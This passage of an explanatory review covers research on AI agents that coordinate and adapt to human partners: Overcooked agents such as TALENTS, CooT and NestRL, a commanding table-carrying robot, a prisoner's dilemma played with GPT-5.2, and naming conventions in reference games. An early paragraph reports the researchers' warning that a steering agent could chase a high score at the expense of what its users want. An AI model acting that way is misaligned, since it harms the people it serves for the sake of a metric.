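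Thirty people tested the finished agent. Ten played one-on-one with it, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one agent per pair. Each person or pair played each of three kitchens once with this agent and once with each of two others, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with diverse partners but without steering. The game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so the agents gained no advantage from acting faster.

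| Kitchen | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The steering agent's four advantages in the table are the only statistically significant ones that Sheng and Paleja report from their 12 planned comparisons. They expected steering to help most in Pipeline, where several steps have to go right before the team earns anything.

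The study didn't measure how people's behaviour changed, so the scores don't show that the agent led people to new ways of playing. The agent may have just been better at its own share of the work. With only one game per kitchen, the study also can't show whether people would have kept following the agent's lead or learned to work around it, as the drivers did.

In the three-player teams, people still trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the five trained teams may not cooperate in the ways people prefer, and warn that a steering agent could pursue a high score at the expense of what its users want. Their agent learns which way of cooperating is better from the score alone, so it can't steer towards anything the score doesn't measure.

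## How are agents trained to adapt to people, and does it work?

Agents learn to adapt by training with many partners and keeping some record of how the current one behaves. Several agents built this way have scored higher with human partners than the agents they were compared with. Whether adapting during play caused the higher scores is less clear, because the studies rarely separate its effect from the effects of better training in general or of what the person learned.

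### Getting along without adapting

Many designers start by training an agent with a varied set of fixed partners. Suppose the agent in the two-counter kitchen can also take the long way round and hand the plate over in person. This works wherever the partner is, but it is slow and earns 7 points instead of 10. Half of the training partners always go left and half always go right.

| Agent's policy | Average score, one episode | Average total, ten episodes with the same partner |
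|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 5 | 50 |
| Always takes the long way | 7 | 70 |
| Goes left, then switches after a miss | 5 | 95 |
| Takes the long way once, then uses the partner's counter | 7 | 97 |

If the agent plays only one episode with each partner, no strategy scores higher than taking the long way. It earns a decent score with everyone, so the agent gains nothing from identifying its partner. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) point out that training with diverse partners can produce this kind of agent, and that some agents learn to ignore their partner altogether.

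Over ten episodes, an agent that first watches its partner and then moves to their counter earns 27 points more than one that never adapts. But the agent can learn to do this only if its memory lasts from one episode to the next and its training rewards the total over all ten.

### Separate modules for rules and conventions

An early design stored what the agent learned about each partner in a separate part of its neural network. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) gave their agent one task module, used with everyone, and a partner module for each partner. The task module takes in the current situation and assigns each action a probability. It also passes a summary of the situation to the partner module, which assigns its own probabilities. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the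 results to add up to 100%.

For example, the task module might give 45% to each counter and 10% to walking away. If the module for a left-counter partner gives 80% to the left counter and 10% to each of the other two options, the agent goes left about 87% of the time.

The agent trains by reinforcement learning with several partners, and the software identifies the current partner for it. A penalty keeps the task module close to the agent's average behaviour across all partners. The module comes to strongly favour an action that is right with everyone, but spreads its probability over the reasonable choices when the right action depends on the partner's convention.

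To adapt to a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, adds a blank partner module and continues training. In three small games, including a one-colour version of Hanabi, this design generally worked better with new simulated partners than designs without the penalty.

Changing a network's weights during play may still be too slow for a person. *CooT* describes a test of this with a different agent, HSP, which had trained with partners that had hidden preferences. When HSP kept updating its weights over 50 episodes with each new partner, it averaged 56.3 points across five Overcooked kitchens, compared with 56.2 without updating. Updating only its last layer didn't help either.

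Shih and colleagues' design also assumes that partners carry their conventions from one task to another. They tested this with 23 pairs of people, who sat in separate rooms and could not talk. Each player chose one of four options, and they scored a point if they both picked the same good one. After each try, each player saw what the other had chosen.

The pairs had five tries at three such problems and then moved on to three new ones. In one new problem, the two good options were the same as in an earlier problem, and the pairs coordinated well on their first try. In another, two options were again good, but not the same two, and the pairs did much worse. A pair with a general rule, such as "take the leftmost good option", could have used it in both cases. The difference suggests that many pairs had instead agreed on particular options.

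This supports the idea that people reuse conventions when the choices stay the same. It doesn't show how well the agent works with people, because nobody in the study played with it.

### Guessing the partner's strategy during a game

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALENTS, an agent that adapts without changing its weights. It chooses among strategies it learned to recognise in training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes how it works more fully.

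The training starts with 500 to 700 recorded games between other agents. A network compresses 50 time steps of one player's behaviour into eight numbers and learns to predict the player's next 50 actions from them. Players who behave alike get similar numbers, so the software can sort them into groups that each represent a strategy. In one kitchen it found 11 groups. The same network then generates new partners from each group, and TALENTS trains with them and receives each partner's group as an input.

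TALENTS has to guess which group a new partner belongs to. At each step, it uses each group to predict the partner's next action, then multiplies that group's weight by p^0.2, where p is the probability predicted for the action the partner took. It rescales the weights, takes 40% of the total, and divides it equally among all the groups. It then plays its learned response to the group with the most weight.

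The equal division keeps the agent from becoming too sure of its guess. Suppose that for 20 steps, one group gives the partner's actions a probability of 80% and a second group gives them 40%. Then the partner changes strategy and the probabilities swap. The second group would need 21 steps to take the lead without the division, but only two with it. However, two odd moves by a partner who hasn't changed strategy could also mislead the agent.

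In simulations, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the equal division kept playing as if it still had the old partner and scored lower in the second half.

The benefit TALENTS gets from telling partners apart depends on the number of groups it sorts them into. In a test with simulated partners, it averaged 651 points with one group, which amounts to treating everyone the same. It averaged 866 with 11 groups, but only 620 with four and 649 with 16. The researchers' method for choosing the number of groups picked 11, the best of the seven numbers they tried.

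The updating rule also has a mathematical guarantee, which the researchers describe as a limit on how badly the agent can perform with an unfamiliar partner. But the rule's losses measure how well the agent predicts the partner's actions, not how many dishes the team delivers. Like external regret, the guarantee takes the partner's actions as given.

The researchers recruited 119 people online to play a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person was in one of three kitchens and played one four-minute game with each of three agents, in random order. The other two agents were GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners, and one that had trained directly with the original population. People manage only three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed the agents to match.

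TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents. People also rated it higher for fluency and trust than they rated the population-trained agent, but not significantly higher than GAMMA. These results exclude people who were inactive or failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that the scores came from about 86 people and the ratings from about 64.

TALENTS can change its guess about its partner many times in a four-minute game. But no one played with the version that lacked the equal division, or with one that treated all partners the same, so the better scores could come from TALENTS' training rather than from its guesses during the game. People also played only one game with each agent, so the study doesn't show whether the partnership would improve over repeated games. TALENTS allows for a partner whose strategy changes, but it does not plan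 around its own effect on that strategy. Li and colleagues suggest influencing partners for future work.

### Using the last five episodes as examples

CooT adapts between episodes. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can adjust its output to fit examples in its input. CooT gives the transformer the current situation and a record of the last five episodes with the same partner.

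The researchers trained CooT on 36 pairs of agents, each with a partner that had particular habits and an agent that had learned a best response to them. They gave CooT five recorded episodes from one pair and a separately drawn situation, and CooT had to predict what the best-responding agent would do in that situation. It couldn't succeed by continuing the recording, so it had to use the episodes to infer the partner's habits.

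CooT starts with an empty record when it meets someone new. After each episode, the software adds the latest play and, once the record is full, drops the oldest, but the weights never change. With simulated partners, scores rose over roughly the first 15 episodes. When the researchers swapped one partner for another, CooT needed between one and six episodes to do as well as it would have with the new partner from the start. This is consistent with a record that takes five episodes to replace completely.

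A longer record of past episodes did not always help CooT. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 33.9 points with a one-episode record, 41.1 with five episodes and 36.0 with seven. The researchers think the older episodes had become outdated, but the simulated partners followed fixed policies, so their habits could not have changed. The older episodes may have been less useful because they showed the partner playing with an agent that had not yet adapted, or the drop may be partly due to chance.

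In the human study, 36 people each played 32 short rounds in Coordination Ring. The rounds were split into four blocks of eight, each with a different agent, in random order. An instruction screen reproduced in the paper describes seven agents in each of three kitchens, but the reported results come from four agents in one kitchen. The behaviour-cloning agent in the table below learned to imitate the best-responding agents and reacts only to the current situation.

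| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 |

CooT had the highest average score with people, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner. But the reported margins for CooT (63.5 ± 9.5) and MEP (53.0 ± 5.1) overlap.

Tests with simulated partners predicted these results poorly. CooT had no advantage with simulated partners in this kitchen. Behaviour cloning did far worse than HSP with simulated partners but better than HSP with people. People may have worked around the behaviour-cloning agent's habits in ways the simulated partners could not. People were probably also easier to work with, since some of the simulated partners had odd preferences, such as avoiding dishes.

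The person and the agent both have time to learn over eight rounds in a row. The paper reports each agent's average score over all the rounds, which doesn't show whether scores rose faster with CooT than with the agents that have no memory of earlier rounds.

People's comments offer some indirect evidence of adaptation. Nine comments described CooT as adapting, compared with five for HSP, four for MEP and three for behaviour cloning. But the behaviour-cloning agent cannot adapt, and one participant still wrote of it, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." That person had probably got better at playing with the agent and credited it with the improvement. Some of the praise for CooT may have the same explanation. CooT's average adaptivity rating was also only slightly higher than MEP's (3.1 compared with 2.9).

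### Training with partners that adapt back

TALENTS and CooT both learned from partners that don't adapt to the agent. The best policy with such partners is often to watch first and then follow, as in the ten-episode example. If the partner has learned the same policy, each waits for the other to choose a counter.

Biswas and colleagues tested this in an Overcooked kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side, so nobody can make one alone. The team has 40 time steps to deliver a salad. The partners can't talk, but they play five episodes in a row and can remember the earlier ones.

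NestRL, the training method that Biswas and colleagues propose, builds partners in levels. The level-0 agents are three hand-written programs, each of which always makes one particular salad. Level-1 agents train with all three and learn to follow whichever one they are paired with. The level-2 agent, which is meant to play with people, trains with ten level-1 agents. This follows Loftin and Oliehoek's suggestion to cap the partner's level of reasoning, one of the ways they proposed to get around their impossibility theorem.

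In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the choice of training partners mattered at least as much as the network design. They trained six designs in two ways, either with the level-0 programs alone or with level-1 partners, and then tested them with new level-1 partners. The designs trained only with level-0 programs succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes, although such agents succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners. After training with level-1 partners, the same designs succeeded in 68% to 92% of episodes. NestRL's own design rose from 63% to 82%, and three of the designs borrowed from earlier work reached 83%, 87% and 92%.

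The test favoured the second kind of training because the new level-1 partners came from the same procedure as the ones used in training, with different random starts. People may adapt differently from these partners.

### Why the partners are frozen

Two adaptive agents that learn together can develop private signals that a new partner wouldn't understand. For example, one agent might happen to step left before it fetches a tomato. If its partner starts to treat the step as a sign that a tomato is coming, the team scores more, and training rewards the first agent for keeping the habit.

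NestRL avoids this by freezing the partners' policies at each level while the next level trains. A frozen partner can't start to rely on the learner's accidental habits. The learner can still influence its partner, but only through behaviour that the partner already responds to.

To see how much private signals matter, Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in the usual way. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but only 18.75% with new ones. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so mismatched recipes did not explain all the failures. The agents trained with frozen level-1 partners lost 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points when they met new partners.

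However, each co-trained agent also learned with only one partner, while the others trained with a set of ten frozen partners. Training with several partners discourages private signals by itself, because a signal that only one partner understands is of little use with the rest. A fairer test of freezing would train an agent with ten partners that all kept learning.

### What the theorem assumes

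Biswas and colleagues also prove that private signals cannot emerge at any level of this training. In their definition, a signalling convention relies on some arbitrary behaviour that has nothing to do with the task, and it is incompatible with every other solution to the game. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The level-0 programs use no signalling conventions.
- At each later level, the learner achieves the highest possible average score with a set of at least two partners, and there is some single policy that is ideal with all of them.
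- The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

If one policy can be ideal with every partner, a learner with the highest possible average across partners must do as well as possible with each one. An agent that relies on a private signal can be ideal only with a partner that shares the signal. No level-0 program shares such a signal, so the level-1 agents can't rely on one. The same argument applies to level 2 and every level above.

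The definition and the second assumption already contain most of the conclusion. Together they imply that the learner is ideal with several partners that don't use signals, and that an agent relying on signals could never be ideal with them. The rest of the proof extends this from one level to the next.

The second assumption is also strong. It fails for the two cooks, because no policy can match both an always-left and an always-right partner in the first episode. It is more plausible in the salad kitchen, where an agent can watch its partner before committing to a recipe, but watching uses up some of the 40 steps. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, which real training rarely finds.

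The definition of a signalling convention is also narrow, since it excludes a habit that works with a few outside partners and confuses all the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will work well with strangers, and the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Waiting and taking the initiative

Biswas and colleagues compared their agents' behaviour with patterns of human-robot teamwork that van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx described in *Becoming Team Members*. These include waiting for a teammate to act, taking the initiative, following a teammate and signalling an intention. An agent "commits" to a recipe when it first picks up an ingredient of the salad the team ends up putting on the plate.

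| Pattern in human-robot teams | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a teammate to act | Level-1 agents committed after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes |
| Taking the initiative | The level-2 agent committed before its level-1 partner in 79.6% of episodes |
| Following a teammate | When the level-2 agent led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time |

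The agents learned these behaviours, which make sense given their training partners. A level-0 program never changes its choice of what to make, so it helps to see that choice before committing. A level-1 partner tends to wait, so the agent has to commit first. Designs trained only with level-0 programs committed first in just 23% to 46% of episodes with level-1 partners, and Biswas and colleagues attribute many of these designs' failures to the resulting deadlocks.

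However, the team's success did not depend significantly on who committed first. Teams with the level-2 agent succeeded in 88.7% of the episodes in which the agent led and 83.1% of those in which it followed. These figures exclude episodes in which nobody put a recipe on the plate, so they leave out the deadlocks that taking the initiative is supposed to prevent.

The fourth pattern appeared in a larger kitchen with six recipes, where each partner could make only two of them. The level-2 agent picked up one ingredient and held it. The partner typically took 12 steps to fetch an ingredient it could work with if it could use the one the agent held, and 29 steps if it could not. After a wrong guess, the agent switched in 61% of episodes to something its partner could make. The switch often came too late, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded, but none succeeded without a switch.

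The agent's first pick-up suited the partner in 87% of episodes. With three types of partner, blind guessing would be right a third of the time. An agent that guessed blindly in the first of five episodes and then remembered the answer would also be right about 87% of the time, so memory of earlier episodes probably explains most of this accuracy. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes in this kitchen, compared with 28% to 41% for designs that had trained only with level-0 programs.

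### When leading takes the place of adapting

Training with adaptive partners can produce an agent that leaves the adapting to them. In the kitchen with three recipes, the level-2 agent may not need to adapt much, because its partners can make any salad and have learned to follow its choice. The level-0 programs never adapt, yet they succeeded about 95% of the time when teamed with agents that had trained with them, compared with 82% for NestRL and its new level-1 partners.

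OpenAI's GPT-6.1, a general-purpose model, had similar success without any training in the game. Biswas and colleagues gave it a written description of the kitchen, a set of high-level actions and a summary of the earlier episodes. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with level-1 partners that could make every salad. With partners that could make only some of them, its success rate was 33% overall, rising from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth. The model easily chose a recipe for a willing follower but was slow to find out what a limited partner could do.

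An agent that has learned to lead may have trouble with a person who also wants to lead. If each insists on a different salad, they are stuck like the two cooks at different counters. The table-carrying robot handled this by estimating how willing the person was to switch, whereas a NestRL agent has to learn any such behaviour from its training partners. Biswas and colleagues did not model partners above level 1. They mention a related method, ConventionPlay, which trains its final agent with both fixed and adaptive partners and might prepare it better for someone stubborn.

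### Who produced the improvement with people?

In the user study, 25 people played in the three-recipe kitchen with NestRL and with PACE. PACE is an earlier method that rewards an agent during training for identifying its partner. The version in the study had trained only with level-0 programs. After a practice episode and two practice rounds, each person played two rounds of five episodes with each agent.

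Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. The two agents' delivery rates with simulated level-1 partners were similar, at 82% and 56%. Results with simulated partners predicted results with people much better here than in the CooT study, but this could be a coincidence because only two agents were compared.

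Deliveries rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the difference between the trends was significant (p = 0.008). Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. This is possible because NestRL carries information from one episode to the next.

But the person was also learning. If NestRL tended to choose the same salad each time, people could have noticed after an episode or two and begun fetching the matching ingredient sooner. That would produce the same upward trend even if the agent ignored everything the person did. PACE tends to wait for its partner, which gives a person less to learn from.

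The payment scheme may also have contributed. People earned a bonus of about 63 cents for each round in which they delivered all five salads, so one failure lost them that round's bonus. At the average delivery rates, and if episodes were independent, people would have lost the bonus by the end of the second episode in 73% of rounds with PACE and 37% with NestRL. Some may then have stopped trying as hard, which would lower the later scores especially with PACE.

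Biswas and colleagues could separate the two kinds of learning by secretly clearing the agent's memory before each episode. If deliveries still rose just as fast, the improvement must have come from the person. They could also have people play with one of the level-0 programs, which cannot adapt. People did play ten practice episodes with rule-based partners, but they were still getting used to the controls, so any improvement would be hard to interpret.

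## Does it help if partners can talk, or if the person can edit the AI?

Talking usually helps if the message is specific and the listener believes it. There is less evidence about editing. In the main editing experiment, people who could rewrite an agent's rules scored higher in one kitchen but not in another, and a stronger agent that nobody could edit did at least as well.

If the two cooks could talk, one could say "I'll use the left counter" before the first episode, and they would score 100 points over ten episodes. Strangers who adapt by trial and error average 95, so talking adds only five points. Talking helps more when there is more to learn. Suppose the cooks make eight kinds of dish, and one of them always uses the same counter for each kind, but the choices follow no pattern. A partner who guesses the first time each dish comes up, and remembers the answer, will miss four times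 on average and lose 40 points, all of which could be saved by hearing the whole list beforehand.

### Commands and explanations

Nikolaidis and colleagues let their table-carrying robot speak. The robot still estimated how readily each person would switch after a disagreement, but it now also estimated their compliance, the chance that they would follow a spoken command. It then planned when to turn the table, when to speak and when to give in.

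Speaking can be a quick way to test whether someone will follow. In the earlier 20-step task, the robot's way earns 5 points a step and the person's way earns 3. Suppose the robot spends the first step on a command, which earns nothing, and yields if the person ignores it. If the chance of compliance is 75%, the team can expect 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 57, or about 86 points, over the remaining 19 steps, compared with 60 for yielding at once. The command raises the expected score whenever the chance of compliance is above about 8%.

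In the experiment, 151 online participants each worked with one of three robots. One robot never spoke. Another could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." The third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," which the researchers intended as an explanation of its behaviour. In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed "I think" from that sentence.

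| What the robot could say | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| A command to turn the table a particular way | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) and than the original explanation (p = 0.003). The explanation did not differ significantly from silence, and the two wordings of the explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The robot spoke only to people who resisted, so those who switched after one disagreement never heard it. The commands therefore seem to have persuaded people to switch who would otherwise have kept resisting.

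People trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one, within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers could not show that people trusted the robot that explained itself as much as the silent one, to within the same margin. Some participants doubted that it knew best, and one wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me."

This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because neither version of the robot's explanation contained a reason. The robot could have said that its camera couldn't see the door from the other position, and people could have checked this against the picture. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing a more informative sentence of this kind. The command also specified exactly what to do, whereas people given the explanation had to work it out from the robot's movements.

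People would presumably have followed the robot's commands just as readily if it had been wrong about the better position. The experiment also covered only one task. Over a series of tasks, people could see whether following the robot helped, and they might comply more or less as a result.

### An agent whose rules people can edit

Most Overcooked agents can't understand a request. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using an agent published by Carroll and colleagues. In Coordination Ring, a player tried to pass onions across the middle counter. The agent did not recognise the plan and stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the player switched to the agent's approach, with each cook carrying their own onions, the team scored 40.

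Paleja and colleagues built an agent that people could correct directly. Its policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about things like what each cook is holding and whether a pot is ready. The answers lead to an end point, or leaf, which gives the probabilities of high-level actions such as "get an onion". For example, if the agent is holding an onion, it might put it in the pot 90% of the time and on the counter 10% of the time.

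Small trees are easy to read but hard to train, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and then removed the branches the agent could never reach. This left only two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other. An agent with a two-leaf tree checks one condition before each choice.

People edited the tree on a screen between games. They could add, remove or change its questions, and change the actions or their probabilities. Someone who wanted the agent to pass onions across the counter could raise the probability of that action to 100%. The tree could have up to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit on editing.

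### Five conditions and two kitchens

The experiment had 50 participants, ten in each of five conditions. Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens, in random order. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the cooks have to pass items to each other. In the Optional Collaboration kitchen, each cook can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn 50 points instead of 30 and are easier to make when the cooks share ingredients.

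| Agent | What happened between games | Significant improvement in the optional kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, edited by the person | The person changed the tree and viewed the result | Yes |
| Tree, retrained by the software | The agent trained for five minutes, then the person viewed the tree | Yes |
| Tree, visible but fixed | The person viewed the tree | No |
| Tree, hidden and fixed | The person waited | No |
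| Neural network, hidden and fixed | The person waited | No |

In the retraining condition, the software updated a model of human play by imitating the person's recent games. The agent then practised with this model for five minutes. If the new policy did worse than the old one in simulation, the software kept the old one, so some people may have played several games with an agent that hadn't changed.

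The neural network was trained with fictitious co-play, which differs from the fictitious play described earlier. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied population of partners, in this case 96 agents saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. The trained agent does not adapt during play.

In Forced Coordination, teams did not improve significantly over the four games in any condition. Teams with the neural network reached significantly higher best scores than teams in any tree condition, although a few people who edited their agent beat all of the neural network teams in the third or fourth game.

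In the optional kitchen, scores rose significantly from the first game to the fourth with both the edited agent and the retrained agent (p < 0.01 for each). In the fourth game, people who had edited the tree scored significantly higher than those who had only viewed it. The network still did significantly better than the retrained, visible and hidden trees, but its lead over the edited tree was not significant. People who could view the tree but not change it got no measurable benefit over those who never saw it.

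### How much did editing help?

The trees started out much weaker than the network. When each played with its own training partner, the tree averaged 315 points in Forced Coordination and the network averaged 403. In the optional kitchen, the tree averaged 171 and the network 295. Editing therefore had to make up for this gap before it could give any advantage. A fairer test would let people edit an agent that began as strong as the network.

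The low starting point may also have made improvement easier. A tree with only three leaves omits a lot, so a person could raise the score by fixing an obvious mistake without teaching the agent how they play. The visible-tree and hidden-tree groups had the same weak agent and did not improve significantly, which suggests that practice alone was not enough. But with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

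The evidence for retraining is weaker than for editing. A significant rise in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, and Paleja and colleagues report no significant advantage for the retrained tree over the visible or hidden one.

Not everyone found editing easy. Ratings of the interface averaged 58 out of 100 and varied widely, and people familiar with decision trees improved more. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public might benefit less. Paleja and colleagues suggest that plain language may be a better way to instruct the agent.

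In Forced Coordination, average scores in the editing group fell after the first game and recovered by the last. The researchers compare this to a theory that human teams go through a period of conflict before agreeing on how to work together. Participants were told to get the highest score they could in the final game, so those with an editable agent had good reason to experiment in the earlier ones, which may be a simpler explanation.

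No group scored close to what was possible in the optional kitchen, where two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408 and two that worked separately scored 306. But people's reactions to the agents did not depend on score alone. In this kitchen, people who edited their agent rated the teamwork as more fluent than people with the hidden tree did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the network.

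### Talk when interests conflict

Players in a prisoner's dilemma may make promises to mislead each other, which cooks who share a score have no reason to do. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

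| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 points each | You get 0, partner gets 37 |
| You defect | You get 37, partner gets 0 | 17 points each |

After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for good, you can expect 150 points from always cooperating and 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 from always defecting. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round loses you 17 points. Starting with cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of having the cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 45), or about 27%. Talking can help by raising a player's estimate of that chance.

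Each person played seven games in one of four conditions. The AI's memory was reset before every game, and people with a human partner switched partners. Everyone knew whether they were playing with a person or an AI.

| Partner and chat | Participants | How often they cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
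| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation before the game produced almost all of the effect of chat. Without chat, the AI still cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, but people did so only 58% of the time. Some may have doubted that the AI would cooperate, and others may have hoped to exploit it.

People without chat learned from experience, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With one chat before each game, the share was already 79% in the first three games, higher than people without chat reached in their last three.

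Further conversation may have added little because the AI was predictable. When cooperation broke down, the person defected first in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the condition. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with an earlier experiment between people, in which chatting before every round raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points compared with chatting only once. People may need to talk again to repair an agreement after one of them breaks it.

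Cooperation was about 8 points higher with the AI than with a person overall, just short of significance (p = 0.051), and 3 points higher in the last three games. However, the two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham. A difference between the participants at the two sites could explain the 8-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat.

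### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in which a player had threatened to punish defection and the partner had defected. In these cases, players could chat before every round.

But these figures combine what people wrote with what the AI wrote. In this condition, people made threats in 1.6% of their 849 contributions to the chats, or about 14 times, so GPT-5.2 made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases. It also wrote nearly all the promises to cooperate if the partner did. The result is therefore mainly about the AI, which kept its promises but left many defections unpunished.

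People may have treated this forgiving partner differently from a human one. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that with chat before every round, 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with the AI and 15% with a person. With a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection, so the estimates are uncertain.

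In a 2018 study, letting people and a learning algorithm exchange messages from a fixed list, including proposals, threats and forgiveness, roughly doubled their rate of mutual cooperation. This brought it to about the level of two people who could send the same messages. The algorithm usually did what it had proposed, while many people broke some of their commitments.

### Do people and language models settle on shared names?

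In the prisoner's dilemma, players already know what "let's both cooperate" means, but in other tasks partners first have to agree on what to call things. Researchers study this with repeated reference games, in which one player, the director, describes a picture and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. Two people might begin with a long description of an abstract figure and end up with a convention of calling it "the ice skater".

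Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether GPT-5 would do the same. Partners played 50 rounds with ten tangrams (figures made of simple geometric shapes), each of which came up five times. They took turns as director and found out after each round whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The first experiment kept data from 109 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

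| Pair | Correct choices, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Down to about 30 |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both settled on stable descriptions, but only the people made them much shorter. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 improved slowly. The person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't use when its turn came to describe the same figure. Directors generally reused more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself but showed no significant sign of doing so with a person.

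Part of the trouble may be that people and the model describe the figures differently. When people were paired with each other, about two thirds of their descriptions were comparisons, such as "the ice skater". When copies of GPT-5 were paired, only 5% were pure comparisons, and most of the rest described shapes and positions or combined these with comparisons.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, and accuracy rose slightly. But the mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people and reused less of each other's wording. A model that shortens its messages on instruction may drop words that its partner was relying on.

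### When the partners can ask questions

The matchers in those games could not reply. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who could chat freely while they matched 12 pictures of baskets four times, keeping the same roles each time. The study included 32 human pairs, 39 human-AI pairs and 18 AI pairs. The AI was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

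Only the pairs of people became more accurate, rising from 80% to over 90%. When the AI directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The AI's descriptions got shorter after the first round, but it kept using new words for baskets it had already described. Some matchers asked questions at first and then gave up.

When the person was the director and the AI was the matcher, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve. The person's descriptions became shorter but reused little earlier wording, perhaps because the person kept looking for a description the AI would understand. In one exchange the researchers reproduce, the AI kept bringing back terms from earlier rounds while the person tried to reach an understanding.

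The collapse with AI directors came partly from a failure to agree on names, but in later rounds the AI also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would cause errors even if the matcher understood every word. Switching off the AI's reasoning may have made these mistakes more likely. In a few follow-up games between AIs, accuracy generally held up better with reasoning switched on, but Zeng and colleagues ran each version at most twice.

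The two studies also disagree about pairs of AIs, which improved in one and got worse in the other. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) examined this disagreement by changing only the prompt style, with the same pictures, roles and models. Pairs with the implicit prompt did not shorten their descriptions, and the difference between model versions did not explain the disagreement.

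Two AIs that use the same words may not have learned them from each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares AI pairs with artificial pairs that keep the task structure but have no shared history. It concludes that the models succeed without forming conceptual pacts, which are names that a particular pair temporarily agrees on. Two copies of one model would tend to describe a picture alike anyway. A person and a model don't start with that similarity, so they have more to gain from adapting.

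### Training a model to be brief and clear

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions for people. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models understood shortened descriptions almost as well as people did but struggled to produce them. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce shortened descriptions through simulated games with another model.

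At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the same picture, and the listener guessed the picture from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed. If "red kite on the beach" and "the kite" both worked, the speaker learned to prefer "the kite". If "the kite" could mean two of the pictures and the listener chose the wrong one, the speaker learned to prefer the longer description.

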